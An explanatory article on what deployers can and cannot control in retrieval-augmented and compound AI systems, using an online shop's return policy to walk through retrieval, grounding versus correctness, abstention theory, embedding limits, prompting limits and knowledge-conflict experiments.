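# What retrieval, grounding and compound systems can and cannot control in a deployed model's answers

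## How a retrieval or compound system produces an answer

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text in reply. Building a leading one from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Organisations therefore commonly use a model that another company has trained. The company that trains and supplies the model is the provider, and the organisation that uses it in a product or service is the deployer.

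A deployer can still influence the answers by giving the model documents to read, adding written instructions, or combining the model with search tools, filters and other models. These measures affect different parts of the process and leave some parts unaffected.

For example, an online shop might use an assistant to answer customers' questions, built on a model the shop did not train. The model's training text included a lot about shops and their terms, and when someone asks the model alone about this shop's returns, it gives a period of 30 days. The shop has since cut the period to 14 days, and its current policy document has the new figure. A customer asks the assistant how long she has to return a pair of shoes.

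### Training and the weights

Inside the model, text passes in numerical form through many layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and the weights together determine how the model turns input into output. Large models have billions of weights. Training sets them automatically, starting from a network that produces nonsense and adjusting the weights a little at a time to improve a score called the training objective.

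In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across an enormous body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly and has absorbed a lot of information. Researchers call this information parametric knowledge; a plainer name is "model memory", meaning what a model can state from its weights alone. Because the next-token objective rewards likely continuations, a model can pick up a return period that was common in the training text whether or not it is still in force, which is how the shop's model learned its 30-day period.

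Post-training then turns the base model into one that follows instructions, refuses some requests and answers in a preferred manner. The training sequence of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is openly documented. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), divides base training into pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer texts. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) lists the stages that follow for the chat version, in order: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines the objective of each. Supervised fine-tuning keeps next-token prediction but applies it to pairs of prompts and good responses. Direct preference optimisation trains the model directly on the contrast between a chosen response and a rejected one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a fixed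 rule checks the output, for instance the result of a sum, and the reward depends on the check. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method that is still common, rewards outputs that suit human preferences. A response can score well on any of these objectives without the model having seen a particular shop's current terms.

Researchers disagree about how much post-training changes a model. According to the influential superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns nearly all it knows in pretraining, and later stages mostly teach format and style. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested a similar idea on six base models and their post-trained versions by comparing what a simple classifier could decode from a model's internal states with the model's answers. For statements with and without negation, the classifier could tell true from false almost perfectly in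 every model. Several base models did not use this information in their answers, but post-training fixed that. When the task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the models' answers distinguished the two less well on average after post-training. The German texts cannot be shared, so outsiders can fully reproduce only the work on true and false statements. Still, the results suggest that post-training controls how a model uses stored information in its answers, and that it can improve answers to some questions and worsen answers to others, so deployers get both effects.

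### What the deployer receives

Some providers publish their models' weights for download ("open-weight"), while others keep the weights and let customers send text to the model and receive replies through a programming interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a case much like the shop's, in which one company designs a customer service chatbot that runs on another company's general-purpose model.

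In either case the deployer usually uses the model's weights unchanged. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents (systems in which a model carries out multi-step tasks with tools) in real use or in pilots. Seventeen used closed models, and 14 used models with no further training. The reason the teams gave was that further training takes a lot of work and has to be repeated when the provider releases a new version, rather than that they lacked the skill. The interviewers found many of the teams through their own professional networks, and they warn against reading the figures as fixed rates for the industry.

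"Fixed" here means fixed from the deployer's side, since the provider may still replace the model. One of the interviewed teams kept older models running next to newer ones because it had developed its instructions and tests around the older models' behaviour. Deployers also can't easily find out what they have bought. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, public knowledge of how developers build, safeguard and evaluate the most advanced models is limited.

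### Retrieval, step by step

The most common way to give such a model current information is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's context before it answers. The context is everything the model reads for one answer, including the instructions and the question. The name RAG comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020).

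The shop first splits its documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) used paragraphs in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* and ended up with about 20 million. Where the splits fall matters, because if the sentence with "14 days" lands in one passage and the exception for worn shoes in the next, the search may find only one of them.

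Next the shop builds an index. The two main kinds are sparse and dense. A sparse index records which words occur in which passage. A dense index uses a second, smaller neural network, called an encoder, to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with related meanings get similar lists. The shop does all this before any customer writes in.

The retriever ranks the passages against the question. With a sparse index, it ranks them by the words they share with the question, and BM25 is a standard formula for this. With a dense index, an encoder turns the question into a list of numbers too. Lewis and colleagues scored a passage z for a question x by the product d(z)·q(x), where d(z) is the passage's list and q(x) is the question's. The better the lists line up, the higher the score. A dense retriever can match "send back" to a passage headed "Returns" even though they share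 no words. It can also rank last year's returns policy just as high as this year's, since the two mean nearly the same thing.

The system keeps the top k passages, where k is a small number that the designer picks (An and colleagues used five). A template then joins an instruction, the passages and the customer's question into a single text. An and colleagues give "You should only use the following documents" as an example of such an instruction. The model then generates its answer from this text, one token at a time.

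### What a document changes

An and colleagues write the last step as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

r = G(i, D_k, q)

Here r is the response, G the language model, i the instruction, D_k the set of k retrieved documents and q the question. Without retrieval, the formula becomes r = G(i′, q), where i′ is a different instruction, and the answer must come from the model's memory. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes generation more generally as a function y = f(x), where retrieval enriches the input x.

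G is the same in both versions. Its weights, which could be written as a subscript θ, have the same values before the shop supplies its policy document, while the model reads it, and afterwards. When the retriever delivers the passage containing "14 days", the input changes, and the output will probably change too. If the retriever misses that passage for the next customer, the model again tends to answer 30. Whether context can act like a change of weights is a separate mathematical question.

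It follows that the deployer supplies the evidence, and training has already settled how the model will use evidence. How readily does the model drop its 30 days when a passage contradicts them? Will it fill a gap in the policy from memory? Those are properties of G. The instruction to use only the documents doesn't escape this, because it is one more input to the same function, and post-training determined how strictly the model follows instructions. (Strictly speaking, G yields a probability for each possible next token and the system usually draws from these, so the same input can produce different answers on different occasions. A document shifts the odds.)

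### The original design and the present one

The system that gave RAG its name worked differently in one respect. Lewis and colleagues trained the retriever and the generator together. They treated the right document as an unknown and summed over the candidates. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z)

where the sum runs over the top k passages z. The factor p(z|x) is the retriever's estimate that passage z is the relevant one, and p(y|x, z) is the generator's probability for the answer given that passage. Training raised p(y|x) for known pairs of questions and answers, with no labels to mark the correct passage. It adjusted the generator and the encoder for questions, and left the document encoder and the index as they were.

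The results were strong for their time. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time, against 34.5% for a far larger model that answered from memory. Another experiment is more telling for a deployer because it showed that replacing the documents updated the system's answers without retraining. The researchers listed 82 offices, such as President of Peru, whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked about each with a Wikipedia index from one date or the other. With an index that matched the year in question, the system named the right leader in 70% of cases for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With mismatched indexes, the figures fell to 12% and 4%.

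The model still drew on what it had learned in training, however. It correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. In another test, the system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway. One passage had a strong influence as the system began the title *The Sun Also Rises*, but that influence faded after the first word. The generator alone, given only the opening words, also completed the title, so the passage had steered the model toward something already in its weights.

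Most deployers today leave the generator unchanged, which limits what they can conclude from the 2020 index-swap experiment. The generator in that experiment had been trained to answer from passages supplied by the same retriever. The shop's model was trained by its provider to use supplied text, but on other documents and for other purposes. It may follow a supplied passage just as faithfully, or more so, given how much models have improved since, but the 2020 results can't establish that.

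### Grounded and correct

Suppose the assistant tells the customer she has 14 days. The supplied documents support this answer, and it is also true. An answer is grounded if the documents in the context support it, even if they are inaccurate, and correct if it is true, whatever the documents contain. *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (Igbekele and Daramola, 2026), a framework for comparing RAG designs, lists the two as separate aspects of trustworthiness, calling them faithfulness and correctness. In the shop's case, an answer can be both grounded and correct, only grounded, only correct, or neither.

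| Passage in the context | Answer | Grounded | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy (14 days) | 14 days | Yes | Yes |
| Current policy (14 days) | 30 days | No | No |
| Expired policy (30 days) | 30 days | Yes | No |
| Expired policy (30 days) | 14 days | No | Yes |

In the third row, every part of the system worked as intended, but the customer still got the wrong return period. The retriever found a passage about returns and the model followed it, but the page had expired. To prevent this, the shop has to remove the expired page from its index, which is routine maintenance and has little to do with the model. The last row could occur with a newer model whose training text included the change.

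A single answer can also combine sources. If the assistant replies that the customer has 14 days and that return postage is free, the first claim may come from the policy and the second from what the model learned in training about shops in general.

Grounding is easier to check than correctness, because a person or a program can compare the answer with the passage, whereas checking correctness requires knowledge of the world. For a return policy the difference between the two is small, because the shop's current document largely determines the true answer. No document determines the side effects of a medicine in that way. Lewis and colleagues acknowledged that Wikipedia, the source they used, will probably never be entirely factual, and that the same is true of any other external source.

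### Compound systems and where they can be controlled

RAG has two components, a retriever and a model, and real products tend to have more. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) defines a compound AI system as one that tackles tasks with "multiple interacting components", including repeated calls to models, retrievers and external tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

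The shop can control several parts of such a system, including what the model reads. It chooses the documents, writes the instructions, and can enforce access rights so that the retriever searches only the logged-in customer's order history. Access rights are an unusually firm control because ordinary code selects which files to open. If another customer's order never enters the context and was never in the training text, the model cannot disclose it.

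A compound system can also choose which model or tool handles a request. A component called a router might send small talk to a cheap model and questions about returns to the retrieval pipeline. If a user asks "what is the last day I can send these back?", the router might call a few lines of code that look up the purchase date and add 14 days. The language model then only has to phrase the result.

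The shop also controls which answers it releases. A checker is a component that inspects a draft answer and passes it, blocks it or sends it back. It could compare any return period in the draft with the policy database and block a draft that lists 30 days. The checker may be a fixed rule or a second model, and experiments are needed to measure how well either kind works.

Zaharia and colleagues claim that compound systems give developers tighter control than training alone. Training influences a model, but they say it is "nearly impossible to guarantee" that the model will avoid certain behaviours, whereas a system can, for example, filter its outputs. Retrieval can also increase users' trust by supplying citations. The argument is plausible, and the access-rights case supports it about as well as any example could. However, the argument is based on how the systems are designed, and the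 article doesn't measure control. Its figures concern performance and adoption, such as a count by colleagues at the software company Databricks that 60% of applications built on language models used some form of RAG. Several of the writers also develop tools for building compound systems. They also warn that a chatbot with a content filter can have security weaknesses that neither part has alone.

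Practitioners appear to have reached the same view. Pan and colleagues, including Zaharia, found that 16 of the 20 teams they studied had the agent follow a predefined workflow instead of planning freely. Systems for outside customers were more restricted, retrieving only from specified document stores and requiring a person's approval at critical steps. Of the 22 surveyed systems for which the researchers had an answer, 59% combined more than one model. Yet reliability was still the developers' biggest difficulty. Because the study did not compare the same system with and without its controls, it is good evidence only of what builders believe works.

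All of these controls operate before or after the model runs. If the shop's checker blocks a draft that contains the incorrect figure of 30 days, the system still needs a correct answer for the customer. It can send the draft back with a note about the error, and the same model, with the same weights, runs again on a longer input. Or it can print the sentence from the policy instead of using an answer from the model.

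## What can be proved about the limits

When the policy document gives 14 days and the model's memory gives 30, the shop's system has to determine which figure the customer gets, if any. Researchers have proved results about that choice, about which documents a retriever can find, and about how much an input text can change the behavior of a model whose weights stay fixed. Unlike an experiment, a proof also covers systems that nobody has built yet, but only if they satisfy its assumptions. Some of the assumptions below differ greatly from the conditions in an online shop.

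### When to answer

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) analyses a system with two sources, the context and the model's memory. Each question has one true answer, and each source yields either a candidate answer or nothing (the policy may not mention worn shoes, for example). The system examines its evidence, which includes the documents, the model's own statements and anything it can compute from them, and then answers or abstains. A right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. The average over many questions, times 100, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

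Write q for the probability, given the evidence, that a candidate is correct. Committing to it has an expected score of

q · (+1) + (1 − q) · (−1) = 2q − 1

which is above zero only when q is above 1/2. The best policy is therefore to take the most probable candidate, give it if its probability exceeds 1/2, and abstain otherwise. Pham and Tran trace this rule to work by C. K. Chow from 1970. Suppose the evidence puts 45% on 14 days, 35% on 30 days and 20% on some other period. Fourteen days is the best guess, and giving it still loses a tenth of a point on average. So a system that only ranks its candidates doesn't have enough information to decide. It needs probabilities that match how often the candidates turn out to be right, a property called calibration.

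The threshold of 1/2 comes from deducting one point for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses c points instead, the expected score is q − c(1 − q), where q is the probability that the answer is correct, and the threshold becomes c/(1 + c). A shop that considers a wrong deadline nine times as bad as a right one is good should have its system answer only when q is above 0.9. A deployer can choose a value for c, but calibrated estimates of q are harder to get.

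### Why fixed rules score on a straight line

Pham and Tran describe a deployment by one number, π, the share of contexts that are right among those that contain an answer. For the shop, π falls each time someone changes a policy and leaves the old page in the index. A fixed rule is any method of choosing an answer that doesn't use π. "Always follow the document" is a fixed rule, and so is a more elaborate method that weighs the model's confidence against the wording of the passage, as long as it works the same way in every deployment.

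Let S(1) be a rule's average score on questions with right contexts and S(0) its average on questions with wrong ones. A fraction π of the questions bring a right context and the rest bring a wrong one, so the overall score is

S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0)

which is a straight line in π. Take two invented rules. Rule A mostly follows the document, and scores +70 on right contexts and −65 on wrong ones. Rule B is cautious, and scores +20 and +10.

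| Share of right contexts (π) | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 70 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 56.5 | 19 |
| 0.6 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.4 | −11 | 14 |
| 0 | −65 | 10 |

The lines cross at π = 0.6, so a deployer who knows π can choose rule A above that point and rule B below it. Suppose a company runs two assistants that receive equally many questions, one over a well-kept index (π = 0.9) and one over a neglected index (π = 0.4). Using rule A for both gives an average score of 22.75, and using rule B for both gives 16.5. Using A for the well-kept index and B for the neglected one gives 35.25. If the deployer can choose from every possible rule, the best scores form a convex curve, the upper edge of all the rules' straight lines, and no fixed rule scores above it at any π.

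Part of this theorem is true almost by definition, since a rule that isn't optimal at some π scores below the optimum there. The size of the gap is what matters in practice, and it depends on the evidence. If every page has a reliable expiry date, a fixed rule can reject expired pages whatever their share, and knowing π adds little. But if wrong pages look just like right ones, a rule has little besides π to base its decision on.

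The derivation also requires S(1) and S(0) to stay the same across deployments. Pham and Tran assume that deployments differ only in π, so that right contexts look alike everywhere and so do wrong ones, which statisticians call label shift. Real deployments will often violate this assumption. A shop's wrong contexts are mostly expired pages, while those of a web search assistant include satire and fraud, and a rule that works on expired pages may fail on satire. Pham and Tran's own system lost its calibration on unfamiliar kinds of passages. The assumption is more plausible for a single deployment over time, where the same sort of page goes out of date at a varying rate.

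Where it does hold, Pham and Tran give an exact way to use π. Suppose a system learned its probabilities on data in which the share of right contexts was π₀. For a candidate that comes from the context, the corrected odds are

new odds = old odds × [π/(1 − π)] ÷ [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

If π₀ was 0.25 and the system gives "14 days" a probability of 0.4, the odds are 2 to 3 and it abstains. For the same page in a deployment where π is 0.75, the correction multiplies the odds by nine, to 6 to 1 (a probability of about 0.86), and the system answers. π can't be determined from a single question, so the deployer has to supply it, for instance by having someone check a few hundred retrieved passages against the current terms.

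### What disagreement reveals

A system could instead measure how strongly the document conflicts with the model's memory, and adjust how much weight it gives the document accordingly. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the document. It averages the two sets of probabilities and computes how far each is from the average.

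Suppose the model alone assigns 90% probability to 30 days and 10% to 14, and adding the current policy to its context reverses these probabilities. The divergence is about 0.53 bits. Now suppose a newer model has learned 14 days, but the document in its context is an expired page listing 30. The model alone assigns 90% to 14 days, and with the document it assigns 90% to 30. The divergence is again about 0.53 bits, although following the document is now wrong.

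By Bayes' rule, the odds that the document is right and memory wrong, rather than the reverse, equal the odds before looking at the signal times the ratio of how common the signal is in each case. If a given amount of disagreement is equally common whichever source is right, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Pham and Tran prove that no rule that relies only on such a signal can beat the best constant choice, which is always to follow the document, follow memory or abstain. They also prove that if documents are right in fewer than half of the conflicts and no more often than memory, leaning further towards the document as disagreement grows can only lower the score. AdaCAD, a published method for combining the two sources, leans this way. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which a deployer who receives only text doesn't have.

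The proof needs more than a symmetric measure, however. Swapping the two sources leaves the measure unchanged, but the swapped cases may not be equally common. If a model gives high probability to the true things it has learned and spreads its probability when it is wrong, strong disagreement will cluster in cases where the document is wrong, and the measure will carry some information about which source is wrong. Whether this happens is an empirical question. Pham and Tran tested part of the premise on GRACE, a benchmark they built, and found support for it there.

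Evidence that bears on only one source, either the document or the model, avoids the problem. A date on the page is evidence about the document alone. To get evidence about the model alone, Pham and Tran ask it for relevant facts several times and count how often each recurs, on the reasoning that facts the model has learned recur more consistently than ones it makes up.

### The threshold that grading rewards

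The rule to answer only when confidence is above 1/2 conflicts with the way developers usually test models. Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability q of being right has an expected score of q, and an abstention scores 0, so guessing has the higher expected score at any confidence above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this for any beliefs a test-taker may have about the correct answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

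For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, guessing has an expected score of +0.3 under right-or-wrong grading and −0.4 under the deployer's scoring. For every probability between 0 and 1/2, guessing is better than abstaining under the first and worse under the second. Kalai and colleagues propose tests that state a threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The deduction is 0 at t = 0, which is ordinary right-or-wrong grading, 1 at t = 1/2, which is Pham and Tran's scoring, and 9 at t = 0.9.

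The theorem is about a test-taker who maximises a score. Applying it to deployed models also requires accepting that developers tune their models to do well on such tests, which Kalai and colleagues argue on the grounds that these tests dominate public leaderboards. The link is direct for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a kind of post-training that often grades results as right or wrong itself, with a reward of 1 when a fixed rule finds the result correct and 0 otherwise. A provider can choose to reward abstention as well, but its customers usually can't tell whether it did.

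A deployer could try to restore the threshold with an instruction. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and stating the penalty for a wrong answer. This helps only if the model follows the instruction and its confidence is still calibrated after training. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts for GPT-4, a model from 2023, showing that its probabilities matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

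Some errors originate in pretraining. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can be used as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if its probability is high enough. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's rate of false statements is at least about twice this classifier's error rate. They derive a more concrete lower bound for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model is calibrated. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, but post-training can undo this, so the exact bound doesn't carry over to the models deployers use. The result still identifies the facts that models recall least reliably, such as one shop's return period, which retrieval can supply.

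Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that every language model must make errors. They list all the models in some class and all possible inputs, then define the true answer to input number i as something other than what model number i outputs. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once, including any second model used to check the answers. They also claim that each model is wrong infinitely often. The printed proof of this contains a slip, but a list that repeats each model infinitely often would repair it. Because the true answers are defined to contradict the models, the argument does not show how often a model errs on the questions customers ask.

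Kalai and colleagues describe a system that makes no errors, if abstentions don't count as errors. It answers questions that are in its database or that its calculator can solve, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The shop could build such a system, but it would answer few questions.

### What a retriever cannot return

These results assume that the retriever has found the right passages. Dense retrievers encode each passage and question as a list of d numbers. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) prove that for a given d, only a limited number of combinations of passages can rank highest.

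The effect is easy to see in two dimensions. Suppose the shop has four pages and the encoder places them on a circle in the order returns, warranty, delivery, gift cards. A question is also a point on the circle, and the retriever takes the two pages nearest to it, which are always neighbours. Only four of the six possible pairs are neighbours, so no question, however it is worded, will retrieve returns and delivery together. A customer who asks whether the return period starts on the day of delivery needs both pages. A third dimension solves the problem. If the four pages are at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, an edge joins each of the six pairs, and a question that points to the middle of an edge retrieves the two pages at its ends.

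For the general case, Weller and colleagues require that every set of k passages out of n be the top result for some question. They also require a margin, so that the worst passage in the set scores at least 2γ above the best one outside it, which protects the ranking against noise. It follows that questions for two different sets must lie at least 2γ apart. Draw a ball of radius γ around each question's point. The balls don't overlap and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, so a comparison of volumes limits their number:

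C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

Here C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. With a million passages and γ = 0.1, sets of 10 need at least 52 dimensions, sets of 100 need at least 425, and sets of 1,000 need at least 3,296. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and web search systems mostly use fewer than 1,000.

Ordinary RAG uses far more dimensions than this bound requires. For An and colleagues' case of retrieving five passages from about 20 million, the formula gives 34 dimensions. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) notes that DPR, a well-known retriever, performs remarkably well on a collection of that size with 768 dimensions. The theorem also assumes that someone may want any possible set of documents, but most sets of five shop pages don't answer any question. The bound starts to matter when users combine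 conditions freely and hundreds of documents qualify, as in a request for every order that shipped late or included a gift card.

Bangachev and colleagues, by contrast, prove that few dimensions can be enough in theory. For sets of k documents from a collection of n, the best possible margin between scores needs a number of dimensions proportional to k · log(n/k), which grows very slowly with the size of the collection. If no margin is required, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents, or 11 for sets of five. The result without a margin is of little practical use because, for 20 million passages, the known construction guarantees a gap between scores of only about 10⁻⁷⁶, which ordinary computer arithmetic would round away.

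The two groups disagree about how many dimensions optimisation needs in practice. Weller and colleagues adjusted the points directly, with no text involved, and added documents until the optimiser could no longer produce every pair. They estimated from a fitted curve that 1,024 dimensions suffice for about 4 million documents. Bangachev and colleagues used a different training objective in the same set-up and needed close to the theoretical minimum of 5 dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. Weller's estimate therefore seems to reflect the choice of objective more than a geometric limit.

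Real retrievers can fail well before the geometry of their embeddings makes failure unavoidable. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short descriptions of people and their tastes, and questions such as who likes apples, each with two correct documents. Leading embedding models of 2025 struggled to find even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results. With only 46 documents, they still missed some in their top 20, although 12 dimensions are enough for that collection when the vectors are set directly rather than produced by a model. Training on similar examples barely helped. BM25, which matches words, came close to a perfect score, but its score fell by almost 90% when the researchers replaced words in the documents with synonyms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that received all 46 documents at once, answered all 1,000 questions correctly. A shop with a few dozen pages might do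 better to put them all in the model's context than to use a retriever.

### How far a context can change a fixed model

Once a passage is in the context, its effect depends on how the model processes text. Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers let each token draw on the tokens before it. For a given token, the layer computes a score s_j for every accessible token j, converts the scores into weights e^(s_j)/Σe^(s_i), which add up to 1, and takes a weighted average.

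Adding extra text, called a prefix, before a question increases the sum in the denominator, so the weight on every token of the question shrinks by the same factor. If two words had weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the prefix takes half of the total, their weights become 0.3 and 0.2, which is still a ratio of 3 to 2. Within this layer, a prefix can add something to the result, but it can't make the model attend more to the second word than to the first. Petrov and colleagues built on this fact in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023), and argued that a prompt can call up skills a model already has but may be unable to teach it a task that needs a new pattern of attention. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) contains a related theorem for a transformer with one layer. Under some conditions on the transformer's fixed weights, there are small sets of examples that no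 prompt can make it reproduce, because the examples share a token whose outputs can't be set independently.

Deployed models have dozens of layers, which weakens both results. Later layers compute their scores from vectors that the prefix has already altered, so the ratios can change there. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), a later paper by Petrov and colleagues, shows that some transformers with fixed weights can approximate any function in a very broad class as closely as desired, given the right prefix. This result shows only that suitable weights and prefixes exist. The prefix is made of freely chosen numbers and may be very long.

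Deployers have neither, because they use the weights they are given and usually write their prefixes in words, each of which corresponds to one of a fixed set of vectors. In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), Li and Liang trained vectors to go before the input. They ranked ordinary text as the least expressive method, trained vectors at the input as more expressive, and trained vectors at every layer as the most expressive. The universality theorem is about the most expressive kind of prefix, so it offers little assurance to most deployers, who use the least expressive.

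Another line of work describes the context as a temporary change of weights. *Learning without training* (2025), by Dherin and colleagues, considers an attention layer followed by a small network whose first step multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention layer's output for a token without the context, and a + Δ its output with the context. The network then computes W(a + Δ). The same result comes from leaving the context out and changing the matrix to W + ΔW, where

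ΔW = (WΔ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives WΔ, which confirms this. The added matrix has rank 1, the simplest kind of change to a matrix, and is the smallest one that works. Real transformer blocks also have connections that bypass the layers, and the formula needs an extra vector to account for them. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to every position in a text, to later blocks and to the normalisation steps that real models use. They tested it on simple regression tasks and left large models to future work.

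Because the equivalence is exact, its interpretation is more of a concern than the realism of its assumptions. The model never carries out the weight change. The change differs from token to token because a does, and it disappears when the context does. The formula also works for any Δ, so it can't show which changes a text can cause. That depends on the attention layers, whose weights are also fixed.

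*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) illustrates the limits of prompting with a toy case. A model is trained to predict flips of coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads and t tails, the ideal prediction is a chance of (h + 1)/(h + t + 2) for heads. A deployer then uses the model where only two coins exist, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. After twenty heads in a row, the right prediction is 80%, but the model gives 95%. If a prompt of 50 heads and 50 tails comes first, the model's prediction after the same twenty heads is 58%, which is too low. No sequence of flips can make the model behave as if there were only two coins, because training fixed how it learns from flips. In the paper's experiments, using trained vectors in place of flips improved the predictions but didn't make them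 optimal, and changing the weights gave more flexibility.

A language model is a much richer predictor than this one, and its training text contains many cases where a document overrides an earlier belief. Getting the model to prefer the shop's policy page is therefore probably well within what a prompt can do. There is less reason to expect a prompt to produce a pattern of inference that training never produced.

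## Experiments that set a document against what the model remembers

The proofs don't show how often a real model follows a document that contradicts its memory. Researchers have measured this since 2021, mostly by asking a model a question without any documents, then asking again with a passage in the context that answers the question but has had its answer changed. In the shop example, the model might answer "30 days" to a question about returns, then get the same question with a policy page edited to say 14, 45 or 300. Over hundreds or thousands of questions, the researchers count how often the second answer matches the page, the first answer or neither.

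The experimenters also have to decide which answer to count as correct. Following the altered passage counts as success if the passage stands for a document newer than the model, but as failure if it stands for a document with a mistake in it. The same output can therefore be scored as correct in one paper and wrong in another, and some published results disagree for this reason.

### Early models kept to memory, later ones to the document

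Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, set the pattern. They trained T5, an early family of language models, to answer questions from a passage. They then replaced the answer throughout the passage with another of the same type, so that a text about the First World War had the United States declaring war on Taiwan instead of Germany. They kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and computed a memorisation ratio

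M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the share of cases in which the model gave the original answer and p_s the share in which it gave the substitute.

The model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute answer in more than half of cases, and it returned to the original answer in up to 20%. A model trained on questions about news articles returned to the original in up to 75%. Many of the remaining responses matched neither answer, and in a sample of 40 of these, almost half were inventions that did not appear in the passage. On questions like those in training, M rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million weights to at least 50% at 11 billion.

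Two further experiments traced the habit to training. When the passages used in training often lacked the answer, the model later ignored passages more. And when Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, M fell from 27.1% to 1.9% on new questions whose answers had also occurred in training. Accuracy on unaltered questions from less familiar material rose by 4 to 7 percentage points as well. So the model could learn to trust its documents, but it learned this through its weights. (The "memory" in this experiment included answers the model had picked up from the same set of questions, which probably made it more stubborn than a model that met a fact once or twice in pretraining.)

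By 2024 the tendency had largely reversed. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places. They multiplied numbers in the documents by factors from 0.1 to 10, shifted years by up to a century, and changed names in ways that ranged from slight to comical.

| Model | Only memory right: followed the document | Only memory right: kept to memory | Only the document right: followed it |
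|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |

The paper's headline finding is that models override correct knowledge over 60% of the time. That is true of the two OpenAI models, but Claude Opus did so at about half that rate. GPT-4o and Claude Opus used correct documents equally well, so Claude Opus's resistance to wrong ones did not come from a general distrust of documents. Greater resistance also did not go with greater general ability, at least as the public measured it, since GPT-4o led a popular ranking of chatbots at the time.

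Correct documents greatly improved accuracy. GPT-4o answered 8.8% of the news questions correctly from memory and 97.1% with the right article. Across all six subjects, its accuracy rose from 46.7% to 94.1%. A deployer with a well-kept index would see mostly this benefit. Wu and colleagues put far more errors into their documents than a normal index contains, and they warn against reading their figures as rates for real products.

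Models resisted large errors in a document more often than small ones. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg, when the reference answer was 30 mg. It answered 45 mg when given a page altered to read 45 mg, but stayed at 20 mg when the page read 300 mg. This is a problem for the shop, because an expired page that lists 30 days instead of 14 contains a plausible error. Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answers. For each 10-percentage-point rise in the probability a model assigned to its own answer, its rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. The relationship is loose, and many confident, correct answers still gave way to the document.

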